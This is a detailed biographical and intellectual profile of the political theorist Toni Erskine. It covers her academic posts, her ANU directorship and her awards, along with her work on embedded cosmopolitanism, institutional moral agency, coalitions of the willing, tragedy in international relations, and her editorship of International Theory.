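# Toni Erskine: career and work in international political theory

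## Education, university posts and honours

Toni Erskine is Professor of International Politics at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where she directed the Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs from 2018 to 2023. She works on ethics and responsibility in international political theory, the study of moral and political questions that cross state borders, such as duties to foreigners and the ethics of war. According to her ANU profile, her research lies at the intersection of the discipline of international relations and moral and political philosophy.

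Much of that research concerns moral agents, which are actors able to deliberate, reflect on their reasons and act on them, so that they can bear duties and blame. A moral agent need not be good. People can hold a general responsible for ordering a massacre because he is a moral agent, while a flood that kills as many people is not one. Ordinary adults are uncontroversially moral agents, and Erskine has spent much of her career asking whether formal organisations, such as states and corporations, are too.

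### Education and early career

Erskine took a first-class honours BA in political science at the University of British Columbia, then an MSc in social and political theory, with distinction, at the University of Edinburgh. *Toni Erskine*, a short biography on Policy Forum, a public-policy website run from ANU, gives the fullest chronology of what came next. It describes her Cambridge PhD as one in political philosophy and international relations, the two disciplines her later work draws on. She did the PhD at Trinity College as a Cambridge Commonwealth Scholar. The biography gives no years for her degrees, but the doctorate came before the research fellowships she held from 1999 to 2002.

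Erskine held two fellowships in Cambridge. She was a postdoctoral fellow at the university's Centre of International Studies, funded by the British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Such fellowships give scholars at the start of a career several years mainly for research. She was also a research fellow of Clare Hall, a Cambridge college for graduate students and senior academics.

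In 2002 Erskine became a lecturer in the Department of International Politics at what was then the University of Wales, Aberystwyth. A lectureship combines teaching with research and is normally the first step in a British academic career. The department, founded in 1919, is the oldest of its kind in the world. Erskine stayed for about a decade. Her book *Embedded Cosmopolitanism* came out in 2008, and in 2009 the university gave her a personal chair, a professorship awarded in recognition of a scholar's work rather than to fill an established post.

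She was also Director of Research and Deputy Head of Department at Aberystwyth, though Policy Forum does not give the years. In a British department, a director of research usually oversees research plans and grant applications, and prepares the department for the national assessments that decide part of its funding. A deputy head helps run the department day to day and stands in for the head.

She left for Australia in February 2013 to become Professor of International Politics at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Trainee officers of the navy, army and air force study there for degrees alongside their military training. It was an unusual setting for someone who writes on the ethics of war, since many of the undergraduates would go on to command troops. According to her profile at The Conversation, she was also Director of Research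 again, and Associate Director, for politics and ethics, of the Australian Centre for Cyber Security. ANU's biography describes the Canberra professorship as a second personal chair, while The Conversation uses that phrase only for her Aberystwyth post.

Erskine has also held visiting fellowships at Oxford, Cambridge, the University of Sydney and the WZB Social Science Centre in Berlin. She held the Lurie-Murdoch Senior Research Fellowship in Global Ethics at RMIT University in Melbourne. ANU lists all these fellowships without dates.

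### The Coral Bell School and her directorship

Erskine joined ANU in 2018 as a professor and as director of the Coral Bell School, which is part of the College of Asia and the Pacific. The school took its present name in 2015 in honour of Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international politics.

The school studies the politics, societies, strategy, security and diplomacy of Asia and the Pacific, and international politics more broadly. According to ANU, it covers the Pacific, Northeast Asia, Southeast Asia and South Asia, and has more than 13,000 alumni. It teaches undergraduates and master's students, trains doctoral researchers and regards advising Australian policymakers as part of its work. It describes itself as the region's pre-eminent centre. One of its current projects, which runs from 2025 to 2028, is on how Southeast Asian states respond to crises at sea. Another is a test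 of how arms control diplomacy affects allies' trust in nuclear guarantees.

Erskine's department, International Relations, is older than the school it belongs to. In September 2024, ANU (2024) was advertising events for the department's 75th anniversary, which puts its founding in 1949. Her appointment made a political theorist head of a school where most people study particular countries and regions, or strategy.

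The dates of the directorship are fairly secure. ANU gives a five-year term, from 2018 to 2023. Policy Forum's biography already calls her director and lists a journal editorship as due to begin in late 2018, so she must have been in office before the end of that year. She took over from Brendan Taylor, who had been acting director since 2016. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Professor Toni Erskine* gives the same dates, but its wording is so close to ANU's that it is hardly separate confirmation.

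Some profiles, including an out-of-date one at The Conversation, still list her as the current director. That profile also lists her UNSW professorship as "present", although she left that post when she moved to ANU.

Much less is on record about what she did in the job, and her biographies give only its title and dates. In October 2018, during her term, the school agreed to collaborate with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre for research on artificial intelligence. Erskine is an associate fellow of the centre, so she probably had a hand in the agreement.

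The second initiative was an annual lecture on Indigenous diplomacy, which began on 7 March 2023, in her last year as director. The University of Queensland's *Coral Bell School Inaugural Annual Lecture on Indigenous Diplomacy* (2023) records that Mary Graham and Morgan Brigg gave the first lecture, on Aboriginal Australian political ordering and its bearing on international politics, and that Penny Wong, the Australian Minister for Foreign Affairs, introduced them. Wong thanked the school for the invitation in the published text of her speech. These sources, both from outside ANU, establish that the school launched the series while Erskine was in charge, but not that the idea was hers. The series continued after her term, and the Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs announced a lecture on Indigenous participation at the United Nations for November 2024.

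The present director is Julien Barbara, a political economist who works on elections, governance and development in the Pacific. According to ANU's *Professor Julien Barbara*, his career began largely in government. He served in Australia's foreign ministry and its aid agency, was a diplomat at the European Union, and ran a programme on the machinery of government for the regional assistance mission to Solomon Islands. That page and a second ANU page with the same title both name him as director, but neither gives a start date, so someone else may have run the school between Erskine and him.

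### The university's restructuring

ANU reorganised its colleges for financial reasons soon after Erskine's term ended. The university had planned for a deficit of about A$60 million in 2024, but by October it was forecasting about A$202 million. In its November implementation plan, ANU (2024) reduced the number of colleges from seven to six and moved several schools between them, effective 1 January 2025.

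The College of Asia and the Pacific lost two schools, the Crawford School of Public Policy and the School of Regulation and Global Governance, to a new College of Law, Governance and Policy. The university received 257 submissions on the overall plan during the consultation, and Crawford's move drew objections. Some staff feared that it would weaken the Asia-Pacific college and suggest that the region mattered less to ANU, and some wanted parts of Crawford to stay. The university went ahead with the move and said that its commitment to the region had not changed.

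The Coral Bell School stayed in its college, which became smaller when two other schools left. The School of Culture, History and Language and the Australian Centre for China in the World also stayed. According to the plan, the departures would lead to no academic or professional job losses.

Another round of savings followed in 2025. ANU's *Change Proposals and Consultation* listed the College of Asia and the Pacific among the areas that would not go through formal organisational change. According to ANU's *FAQs*, the college would meet its target through retirements, natural turnover and control over which vacancies it filled. These measures can still shrink a school, but they do not abolish occupied posts.

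Erskine seems to have kept her post through the restructuring. ANU's profile still lists her as a professor in the same department, as does *Toni Erskine*, a listing by Carnegie Council, an American organisation for ethics in international affairs. Her departure from the directorship had no evident connection with the restructuring, since her five years as director ended before ANU proposed it.

### Awards

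Her two main honours come from the International Studies Association (ISA), the largest professional body for scholars of international relations. The earlier one is its Notable Book Award in International Ethics for 2008/2009, which The Conversation reports went to *Embedded Cosmopolitanism*, her book on duties to strangers and enemies.

The later honour, the Distinguished Scholar Award in International Ethics, recognises a career. Carnegie Council (2019), writing when its president, Joel Rosenthal, was about to receive a Distinguished Scholar Award at the ISA's Toronto conference, explained that the association gives it for "life achievement" and that nominees have typically made major contributions through both their own research and writing and their mentorship of others. The University of St Andrews' *ISA Ethics Section Distinguished Scholar 2021*, which records Anthony Lang's award,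 identifies the association's ethics section as the body behind the prize. The award therefore reflects the judgement of specialists in Erskine's field rather than that of the ISA's membership as a whole.

The year of Erskine's award is unclear. ANU and the Australian Institute of International Affairs both call it the 2024-25 award, but the University of Utah announced that Brent Steele, a political scientist there, had won the 2024-2025 Distinguished Scholar Award from the same ethics section. *Professor Toni Erskine*, a biography from IPAA ACT, the Canberra branch of Australia's public administration institute, dates her award to 2024, and ANU's profile records a prize of hers in April 2024. Rosenthal collected his at a spring conference, so Erskine most likely received hers in spring 2024 and Steele his in the next round, with each university using a label that spans two years. They could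 also have shared the award. The biographies that credit her with the honour all read like versions of one text, so together they provide about as much evidence as a single source.

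## Duties to strangers and the responsibility of institutions

Erskine became known for two arguments, which she developed largely at Cambridge and Aberystwyth. The first is that people can owe duties to foreigners, and even to enemies, without stepping outside the communities that formed them. The second is that states and international organisations can have duties and be blamed in their own right.

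### Impartialists and communitarians

Ethical cosmopolitans hold that all human beings have equal moral standing, whatever their country or religion. Most are impartialists, who judge conduct from a standpoint independent of particular ties and loyalties. Erskine discusses two at length, the political theorists Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge.

In *Partiality Against Parochialism?* (2010), a review of Erskine's book, Schemmel explains that impartialists allow parents to favour their own children if the reasons for doing so are generally acceptable. A mother may put her daughter first because family ties are part of a good life for almost everybody, but not simply because the girl is hers. This standpoint is attractive because people can use it to criticise any existing arrangement, including those of their own society.

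Communitarians object that real people do not reason like this. In their view, people become moral agents inside particular families, faiths and political communities. These memberships are "morally constitutive", meaning they make up the self that judges. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defended patriotism on roughly these grounds. The drawback is that fellow members come first, and outsiders may be owed very little.

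Erskine separates this debate into two questions, a distinction Hoover (2010), in *Book Review*, finds useful. The first is whether moral reasoning starts from a detached standpoint or from within a community, and the second is who has equal standing. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. John Rawls's later work, as she reads it, combines detached reasoning with a limited circle of equals. She sets out to defend the reverse combination, in which moral reasoning starts within communities and everyone has equal standing.

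### The argument for embedded cosmopolitanism

Erskine outlined this position, which she calls embedded cosmopolitanism, in *'Citizen of nowhere' or 'the point where circles intersect'?* (2002) and developed it in her 2008 book. She accepts the communitarian premise that membership in communities is morally constitutive, but denies that these communities must have territorial borders.

Michael Walzer, the American theorist of just war, distinguished the community from the state, but Erskine argues that he still tied communities too closely to geography and treated them as mutually exclusive. To explain duties to outsiders, he fell back on a minimal universal morality. She thinks this clashes with his own view that moral reasoning begins within a community.

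Erskine draws on feminist thought to move beyond Walzer's position. The psychologist Carol Gilligan described a style of moral reasoning that begins from care for particular people and gives the state no special place. On its own, this reasoning could leave out anyone a person does not happen to care about. Erskine therefore turns to the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, who pointed out that people belong to communities of choice as well as communities of place. These memberships overlap, and many cross borders. Erskine's examples include the European Union, the Catholic Church and Greenpeace.

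In *Embedded Cosmopolitanism*, Erskine argues that a moral outlook rooted in particular communities need not be parochial, because those communities overlap. A Catholic in Manila and a Catholic in Kraków are foreigners to each other but belong to the same Church. If people have enough ties of this kind, hardly anyone is an outsider in every respect, and equal moral standing can extend through these ties.

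### Enemies and civilians

Erskine tests the argument on war, where shared ties are under the most strain. She asks whether someone who takes local loyalties seriously can still defend the rules of restraint, including the ban on targeting civilians, which had become contested in the "war on terror".

An impartialist holds that civilians on the other side matter morally because they are human beings like any others. Erskine looks instead for links between the warring communities. Some are cultural or religious practices common to both sides. Another is a "community of soldiers", whose members recognise one another across the front line. When a soldier hesitates to shoot an enemy he can see clearly, she attributes this to his recognition that the man is "like me", rather than to a thought about humanity in general.

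This works better for soldiers than for civilians. A civilian does not belong to the community of soldiers, so its code can protect her only indirectly, if it forbids killing the unarmed. The soldier then has a reason to spare her, but he seems to owe this restraint to his profession more than to her. A direct duty would need some other tie, such as a common religion. Both sources of duty are weakest in a conflict like the war on terror, where the enemy often does not fight as a soldier and political leaders describe the two sides as good and evil.

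Erskine saw the danger that such ties could be cut. Her chapter on war ends with the polarising policies of the George W. Bush administration, and Richard Vernon (2009), reviewing *Embedded Cosmopolitanism*, observes that the book here becomes an argument about how to protect them. Hoover thinks her treatment of civilians and torture shows how well she understood the state's influence on people's moral lives.

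### What the reviewers disputed

Vernon, a political theorist at the University of Western Ontario, called the book "exceptionally fair-minded" and its use of Friedman decisive. But he doubted that seeing an enemy as "like me" differs much from seeing him as human. He also noticed that in Erskine's account shared practices sometimes come before a shared identity and help to create it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that identity is basic. Finally, he worried that modern weapons often kill at such a distance that killer and victim have no experience of each other, in which case an idea of common humanity that needs no personal connection may matter most.

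Hoover admired the book's clarity and rigour, especially its long examination of Walzer, although he thought it misrepresented Walzer in places. He was less satisfied with the constructive half. He thought the survey of other theorists took up room that Erskine needed for her own position, and that she never defended the goal of equal standing for all. He asked why moral concern should not vary with communities if communities are plural and changing.

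Schemmel raises the most practical objection. A person with many overlapping memberships has many claims on her attention, and some will conflict. Impartialists can offer one set of duties to everyone, and traditional communitarians can rank compatriots above strangers, but embedded cosmopolitanism has no comparable rule. Erskine could rank the memberships from global to local, but Schemmel points out that impartialists already recommend this.

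All of this assumes that the ties exist, which raises the question of what a person owes to someone with whom she shares no community. Erskine considers her result conditional. She does not claim that such people will always have something in common, and she writes that an inclusive outlook "must be actively pursued". She also does not base duties on merely possible relationships, because almost any two people could have a relationship, and her view would then be hard to distinguish from impartialism.

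Erskine's remedy is to build and maintain communities that include more people. This is sensible, but it does not settle what anyone owes excluded people in the meantime. It also leaves open why members should admit outsiders. Saying that outsiders already count equally relies on the impartialist's premise, while appealing to a community's own values gives no reason to communities whose values are less generous.

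This criticism is less damaging given the book's aim. Erskine presents her position as the most promising approach for someone who starts from a situated view of the moral agent and hopes to reach equal standing for all. She does not try to prove that one should start there, and Hoover is right that she takes the goal of equal standing for granted. Her argument offers much to a communitarian who wants to be a cosmopolitan, but someone who only wants to know whether a friendless stranger has a claim on her will find the impartialist's answer more secure.

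### How an institution can be a moral agent

Saying that somebody ought to help a stranger doesn't specify who should do it. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said of the Rwandan genocide that "the international community" was guilty of sins of omission. Erskine thinks that blaming the international community amounts to blaming nobody, because it cannot decide or act as a body. In *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), she argued that calls to action mean little until someone identifies the agents that can answer them, and that these are often institutions.

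Her term for an organisation that can itself bear duties and blame is an institutional moral agent. She drew on two philosophers. Peter French had distinguished mere collections of people from organisations whose identity is more than that of their members, and had argued that corporations can be moral persons. Onora O'Neill had pointed to parallels between the capacities of institutions and those of individuals. As Erskine restated the model in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014), a group qualifies if it has:

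1. an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
2. a decision-making structure that can commit it to a course different from the one some or all of its members favour;
3. ways of turning its decisions into action;
4. an identity over time;
5. a conception of itself as a unit, so that it is not merely a label applied by outsiders.

Most states meet Erskine's criteria for moral agency. They persist while their citizens and governments change, their legislatures adopt laws that no single member would have written, and their officials carry those laws out. A crowd may move together and even share a purpose, but it has no procedure for deciding against the wishes of the people in it, and it soon disperses. Groups can meet the criteria to different degrees, so some cases are borderline. Erskine regards NATO and the Arab League as possible moral agents, and doubts that a failed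 state still has the necessary decision-making structure.

An institution is blameworthy for failing to act only if it is a moral agent and had the freedom and resources to act. In the 2001 article, Erskine compared states that govern themselves with "quasi-states", which are sovereign only in name. It would be unfair to blame a quasi-state for failing to do what only a functioning state could have done, just as it would be unfair to blame a person in chains for not attempting a rescue.

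The UN is a harder case, since it depends on its member states for troops and money. In *Blood on the UN's hands*, Erskine accepts, cautiously and with some qualification, that it can be a moral agent. The UN has accepted a duty to intervene against mass atrocities and claims the sole right to authorise others to do so. In her view, it therefore fails in its duty if it neither sends troops nor approves another force.

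Erskine edited *Can Institutions Have Responsibilities?*, a collection in which other scholars also address the question, dated 2003 in some listings and 2004 in others. The volume tests the idea of the institutional moral agent on states, transnational corporations, the UN, NATO and international society, and its cases include the Kosovo campaign. It reprints her 2001 article and includes an essay in which the international theorist Chris Brown compares coalitions of states to vigilante bands, an analogy she later took up.

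### Blaming and punishing states

Many philosophers think that only individuals can be moral agents. One reason is that institutions have no inner life. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) reports that followers of Kant would therefore call states and corporations "quasi-moral agents" at best, while critics find the Kantian standard too strict. Another reason, given by the philosopher Larry May, is that groups do not exist in their own right. In his view, there are only individuals and the relationships between them.

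Erskine answers that blaming only individuals often misses part of what happened. An organisation's rules, procedures and culture shape what its members do, and it can reach decisions that cannot be reduced to their separate choices. The legal record gives her some support. *Excesses of Responsibility*, an article on the trials of people accused of atrocities, points out that prosecutors charge defendants with taking part in "joint criminal enterprises", and that Bosnia and Croatia tried to hold Serbia itself responsible for genocide at the International Court of Justice. In Erskine's view, blaming a state does not excuse its leaders or soldiers, because moral agents exist at several levels at once and each can be responsible for its own part.

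That reply is strong against anyone who thinks individual blame is always enough, but weaker against the Kantian, who can agree that institutions shape events and still deny that they are moral agents. One can also hold states responsible without settling whether they are moral agents. Fleming (2017), in *Moral Agents and Legal Persons*, contrasts the view that states are responsible because they are moral agents with a "functional" theory, on which they are responsible as legal persons.

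Punishment is more troubling than blame because a state has no body to imprison, and sanctions against it may leave its citizens hungry. Erskine took up this problem in a 2010 article, *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls*, about the danger of harming "innocent" individuals while punishing "delinquent" states. The title alludes to an old remark that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick.

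Erskine argues that an institution can bear duties without being a "moral patient", a being to which others owe duties for its own sake. She disagrees here with French, who gave organisations the same moral standing as human beings. Unlike its people, who can suffer and who keep all their rights, a state does not suffer and has no right to exist for its own sake. A state that starts a war of aggression may thus become a legitimate target of defensive force, but those who use that force must still limit the suffering of its population.

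She also distinguishes punishment that falls directly on a state's people from what she calls "overspill", the indirect harm they suffer when a damaged institution can no longer provide things they depend on. Even a penalty aimed carefully at a government can cause overspill, for instance by disabling the ministry that runs the hospitals.

These distinctions limit what anyone may do to a guilty state, but they do not provide a punishment that affects only the state, and Erskine has wondered whether it is possible to punish a corporate body at all. Her theory can hold without such a punishment, because blame can still support demands for an apology, compensation or reform. However, taxpayers who opposed the wrong may end up paying the compensation.

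### Coalitions of the willing

Erskine's 2014 article is about groups that fall between a crowd and an institution. A coalition of the willing, such as the one the United States led into Iraq in 2003, is a temporary, self-selected group of states, and sometimes other organisations, formed to deal with a particular crisis. Erskine asks who must act under the "responsibility to protect", the principle that others should protect a population from atrocities when its own government does not. The question is most urgent when the UN fails to act and no single state can do the job alone.

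A coalition is not a moral agent by Erskine's criteria. It sees itself as a group, but its members decide by bargaining, with no decision-making structure above them, and it does not exist before the crisis that calls for it. Duties and blame must therefore fall on the members. But Erskine was uneasy about stopping there, because if each state is too weak to act alone, each has an excuse, and none has failed in a duty while the killing goes on.

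Erskine found a solution in a thought experiment by the philosopher Virginia Held. Three strangers come upon a man bleeding under a collapsed building. Lifting any beam takes all three of them, but each has a different plan, and they argue until he dies. Held concludes that the strangers are to blame for failing to agree on a way of deciding what to do, but not for failing to carry out the rescue.

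Erskine thinks this is too lenient on the pedestrians, since any of the plans would have worked and each of them could have given way. She also doubts that they had time to organise. States facing an atrocity, by contrast, do need to deliberate, because some interventions make matters worse. They often have time to do so, because the perpetrators stockpile weapons and incite hatred beforehand. She concludes that when no better option exists, each capable state has a duty to help form a coalition and then to take part in it.

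Members of such a group can achieve together what none could achieve alone. Erskine calls this "joint purposive action", which requires compatible interests, a willingness to cooperate and some capacity to deliberate. Because each member can do more as part of the group, she expects more of each and would blame each more for failing, rather than dividing the responsibility among them. States that could have formed a coalition but did not are also open to blame, which removes the incentive to stay out.

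She applied this to Libya in 2011, where a coalition acted on a Security Council resolution. If the cause was just, she argued, the states involved were obliged to act, and without a resolution they would probably still have been obliged to form a coalition. This is her most contentious claim, because UN members had agreed in 2005 to exercise the responsibility to protect only through the Security Council, and a duty to act without the Council's approval could give powerful states a pretext for war. Erskine admitted that states had used coalitions in this way. She proposed explicit guidelines on when a coalition is necessary but left their content for later work, so it is hard to judge how much protection they would give. She added that states must also reform the formal organisations whose failures make coalitions necessary.

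The philosopher Stephanie Collins made the opposite objection, that Erskine had asked too little of coalitions. In *Are 'Coalitions of the Willing' Moral Agents?* (2014), Collins imagines the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey choosing a commander for an intervention in Syria. Each wants its own general, but all settle for their second choice, General Texas, whose poor orders kill many people. Each state can truthfully say it preferred someone else. Collins concludes that the coalition made the decision and deserves the blame.

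Erskine could reply that each state can answer for agreeing to General Texas, because the choice needed consensus, each state could have refused, and each preferred him to having no coalition. Collins's other point is harder to answer. States also make many decisions by negotiation, and Erskine does not say exactly what makes a procedure formal. NATO decides by consensus too, yet she thinks it may be a moral agent. The difference would have to lie in NATO's permanence and standing procedures, which suggests that a coalition that lasted long enough could become a moral agent. A decade later, Erskine still did not count coalitions of the willing as moral agents.

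Erskine planned to defend the criteria more fully in a monograph, *Locating Responsibility: Institutional Moral Agency and International Relations*. In her notes to the 2014 article, she describes it as "in preparation" and refers to particular chapters, including revised versions of her articles on quasi-states and the UN. The book does not seem to have come out, and her Australian National University profile does not mention it. Readers still have to piece the theory together from articles and chapters written over more than a decade.

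## Edited books and the journal International Theory

While her book on institutions remained in preparation, Erskine edited other people's work on a much wider range of questions. *Can Institutions Have Responsibilities?* had been close to her own research, but her two later collections, on tragedy and on the state of international relations theory, went well beyond it. From 2019 to 2023 she also helped to run a journal, *International Theory*. Editors may disagree with much of what they publish, so Erskine's own opinions are easiest to find in the introduction that she and her co-editor wrote for the tragedy book. The journal's contents show little more than what she and her colleagues thought worth discussing.

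### What tragedy means in world politics

Erskine and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow edited *Tragedy and International Relations*, a collection that uses the word "tragedy" more narrowly than people do when they apply it to almost any terrible event, such as an earthquake. According to the abstract, tragedy is an ancient kind of plot associated with hubris (overconfidence), conflicts between values, and deliberate actions with results very different from those intended.

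The Greek historian Thucydides was the first to apply this plot to relations between states. In his history, Athens sends a great fleet to conquer Sicily and loses nearly all of it. In the twentieth century the idea became central to the school of classical realism. Its members, such as Hans Morgenthau, thought that struggles for power were permanent and that good intentions could make them worse.

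In *Understanding Tragedy and Understanding International Relations*, their introduction to the book, Erskine and Lebow (2012) draw on Aristotle's account of how tragedies work. Aristotle called the mistake that brings the hero down *hamartia*, or missing the mark. Erskine and Lebow prefer to read this mistake as a result of the whole situation, including forces the hero does not control, though many readers take it to mean a flaw in the hero's character. A play in which the hero simply chose evil over good would be a melodrama rather than a tragedy.

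In the hardest cases, every option does serious wrong. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain had few ways to attack Germany except by bombing its cities, and its bombers were too inaccurate to spare civilians. Michael Walzer, whose account of community Erskine had criticised in her first book, argued that a "supreme emergency" of this kind could override the ban on attacking civilians. The philosopher Brian Orend calls such a situation a moral tragedy, since leaders must either kill innocent people or risk abandoning their own population to slaughter or slavery.

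Erskine and Lebow use Orend's account and point out that he added the idea of tragedy to Walzer's description of the emergency. Calling the emergency a tragedy matters after the war, because someone who thinks it simply made the bombing right has nothing to regret, while on the tragic view the government still wronged the people it killed.

### The dispute over whether tragedy helps

M. D. Crosston, who reviewed Erskine and Lebow's collection for the American library magazine CHOICE, traces its argument to a debate in a café. Mervyn Frost, James Mayall, Nicholas Rengger and Lebow then took it up in the journal *International Relations* before the book appeared, and all four wrote for the first part of the collection.

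According to Lebow's reading of the other three in *Tragedy, Politics and Political Science* (2005), they all expected complicated policies to have unintended and mostly bad consequences, especially where people hold competing ethical views. They disagreed about whether anyone could do much about this and whether the idea of tragedy added anything.

Frost was the most hopeful. He argued that actors who each do what their own values require can together bring about an outcome they all think is terrible, and that people who understand this can try to change the arrangements that put them in that position. He thought that global civil society, the network of people and groups who claim rights across borders, might help transform the international system. Mayall was less confident that any such transformation would happen.

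Lebow believes that tragedy is a permanent part of human life, but not that people should resign themselves to it. In his view, both Thucydides and Morgenthau thought people could learn from art, history and experience, and he expects that states can still make large improvements in human rights and conflict management. Catherine Lu, another contributor, had drawn a similar moral from Lebow's earlier work on realism, arguing in a review for Carnegie Council that a tragic view of politics should lead the powerful to acknowledge their responsibility.

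Rengger doubted that tragedy was of much use outside the arts. Lebow explains that Rengger drew on an exchange between Morgenthau and the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who had objected to Morgenthau's use of the term. Rengger's doubt is reasonable. A playwright arranges events so that an audience can find meaning in the hero's fall, but nobody arranges a war for that purpose, so calling a war a tragedy may give it a shape it never had. Anyone who already distrusts grand schemes for improving the world can also be cautious without studying Greek tragedy.

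The word "tragedy" could also serve as an excuse. Several contributors discuss the war on terror and the invasion of Iraq, and a government that started a disastrous war would no doubt rather have it called a tragedy than a crime. Erskine and Lebow have a partial answer. They accept that scholars disagree about how far fate controls events in Greek drama, but observe that audiences still feel that the outcome depends on the characters' decisions. If so, people can call a war tragic and still blame those who chose it.

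This answer is hard to reconcile with their reading of *hamartia*. If the mistake comes out of the situation and the hero could not have avoided it, it is unclear what the hero should have done differently, or how knowing about tragedy would make such mistakes rarer. The best reply is probably that people can do more to prevent a dilemma than to escape from one. Erskine and Lebow compare two plays in a note that illustrate how sound institutions can prevent tragic choices and clumsy ones can create them. In Aeschylus's trilogy about the house of Atreus, the goddess Athena intervenes in a blood feud and makes the city's courts the proper place to settle such disputes, which saves Orestes and ends the killing. In *Romeo and Juliet*, the prince of Verona also intervenes in a feud, but he does so by making duelling punishable by death, which sets off the events that end in the lovers' suicides.

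### What the editors concluded

Erskine and Lebow left the dispute open and asked whether tragedy offers a plausible way of looking at international relations, what it can teach, and whether that knowledge can make tragic outcomes rarer or less severe. They report that their contributors "by no means agree" on the answers, though all think the questions are crucial.

The editors do commit to one lesson, that people in a conflict should not assume that they alone can see what justice requires. They find the same insight in just war theory, which separates whether a war is just from how soldiers may fight it, so a just cause does not excuse an army's atrocities. Erskine and Lebow also cite the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who urged restraint partly because nobody can be certain that his own side is right. They conclude that people should be humble in their claims to justice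 and moderate in their use of force.

The lesson is sensible, but the example of Vitoria supports Rengger's view as much as the editors'. Vitoria reached the same conclusion through theology and law, so tragedy is evidently not necessary for reaching it. Erskine and Lebow could answer that leaders who know the principle still forget it when they feel sure of their cause, and that a play may show the danger more vividly than a treatise. Tragedy would then be valuable as education, even if it explains little about why wars happen.

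The publisher lists the book as a 2014 Outstanding Academic Title from CHOICE, which advises academic libraries on what to buy. Crosston highly recommended the book and called its aim "almost absurdly bold", but he cared more about the quality of the discussion than about whether the contributors had proved their case.

### *International Relations Theory Today*

Erskine's next collection was a new edition of *International Relations Theory Today*, a well-known book of essays on the state of the field. Ken Booth and Steve Smith edited the original (Booth and Smith 1995) when both were professors at Aberystwyth. The Cold War had recently ended, which few theorists had foreseen. Booth and Smith started from the premise that theory was going through major changes, partly because the world had changed and partly because of wider disputes in the social sciences and humanities. Smith's opening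 chapter was on how the discipline had pictured itself, and the next, by Fred Halliday, was on what the end of the Cold War meant for theory.

Two decades later, Erskine replaced Smith as co-editor. For the second edition of *International Relations Theory Today*, Booth and Erskine (2016) kept the title and general purpose but commissioned new work. The first part, "Contestations", opens with Nicholas Onuf's chapter "Five Generations of IR Theory". Onuf begins by returning to Smith's chapter in the first edition, which he thinks is still important, so readers can follow one argument about the field's history across both editions.

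Booth and Erskine present international relations as an argumentative discipline, in which disagreement is normal and often useful. Steven Lamy, a scholar at the University of Southern California who endorsed their book, notes that they included both problem-solving and critical theorists, terms that come from the Canadian scholar Robert Cox. A problem-solving theorist takes the existing order more or less as given and tries to make it work better, for example by designing a treaty that is harder for states to cheat on. A critical theorist asks how that order came about, whom it benefits, and whether people could replace it. The two groups often fail to address each other's arguments, which is a good reason to include both in one book.

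The publisher's description of Booth and Erskine's book sets ambitious aims for theorists, who should not only describe world politics but also "explain, analyse, prescribe and possibly re-imagine" it. On nuclear weapons, for example, one theorist might explain why states acquire them, another might prescribe limits on their use, and a third might imagine how states could feel safe without them. The publisher also promises that the book will help readers take part in debates about the main political dilemmas of the time. Erskine's own research is mostly prescriptive, but the book's design gives that kind of work no special priority.

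### The founding and remit of *International Theory*

Duncan Snidal, then at the University of Chicago, and Alexander Wendt, of Ohio State University, were the founding editors of *International Theory*, which Cambridge University Press publishes three times a year. The first issue came out in March 2009 and opened with their essay "Why there is International Theory now". Erskine, still at Aberystwyth, was on the editorial board from the start, as was David Welch, with whom she later edited the journal.

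The journal's subtitle is "A Journal of International Politics, Law and Philosophy", and its stated aim is to promote theory about the "positive, legal, and normative aspects" of world politics. Positive theory is about how things are, and normative theory is about how they ought to be. If several states blockade another, a political scientist may ask why they joined in, a lawyer whether the blockade is legal, and a philosopher whether it is just. Most journals specialise in one of these questions. Snidal and Wendt wanted the people working on each question to read one another's work.

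Two of the six pieces in that first issue were close to Erskine's subject. John Parrish wrote on collective responsibility and the state, and David Karp wrote on the human rights duties of transnational corporations. Snidal and Wendt were already publishing work on responsibility in the journal a decade before Erskine became an editor.

### Her term as editor

ANU calls Erskine "Editor" of the journal from 2019 to 2023, while Policy Forum, in an earlier biography, announced a five-year term as "Co-editor" from late 2018. "Co-editor" describes the job better, because she shared it with two others. The front matter of International Theory (2022) lists Erskine, Stefano Guzzini and Welch alphabetically as "Editors" and names no chief editor. Guzzini worked at universities in Rio de Janeiro and Uppsala, and Welch at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

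The team probably took over in early 2019. The Danish Institute for International Studies, where Guzzini was also a senior researcher, announced in DIIS's *International Theory* that the three had been editing the journal since March of that year. The institute's research database, in DIIS's *International Theory (Journal)*, dates his editorship from 2020 to August 2023. The later start must be a mistake or a quirk of the database, because the November 2019 issue already names all three. They succeeded Snidal, Wendt and Christian Reus-Smit. Reus-Smit had joined the two founders by 2016, and all three stayed on as co-chairs of the board.

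In the November 2019 issue of International Theory, the new editors repeated the wording of the journal's 2009 statement of aims, which welcomed theory "of all varieties and from all disciplines". They told authors that papers mainly about evidence or policy were "not a good fit". Authors could submit papers of up to 15,000 words, which is long for a journal article, though shorter papers had an advantage.

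By 2022 the statement was more specific, giving institutional design and practical ethics as examples of problems that need more than one discipline. Both examples would suit Erskine, but nothing shows that she wrote the passage.

The issues from her term were as varied as these aims suggest. In November 2021, International Theory carried a symposium on theory and practice, guest-edited by Hannes Peltonen and Knut Traisbach. The March 2023 issue, whose contents a blog on international law posted as *New Issue* (2023), includes articles on human rights, the right to diplomacy and the place of a just peace in just war theory. In the same issue, Thomas Gehring and Kevin Urbanski wrote about how international organisations can be actors even when their member states dominate them, which is close to the problem Erskine faced with the UN. Publication of the article does not show that she accepted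 their theory, since anonymous referees reviewed every submission and she was one of three editors.

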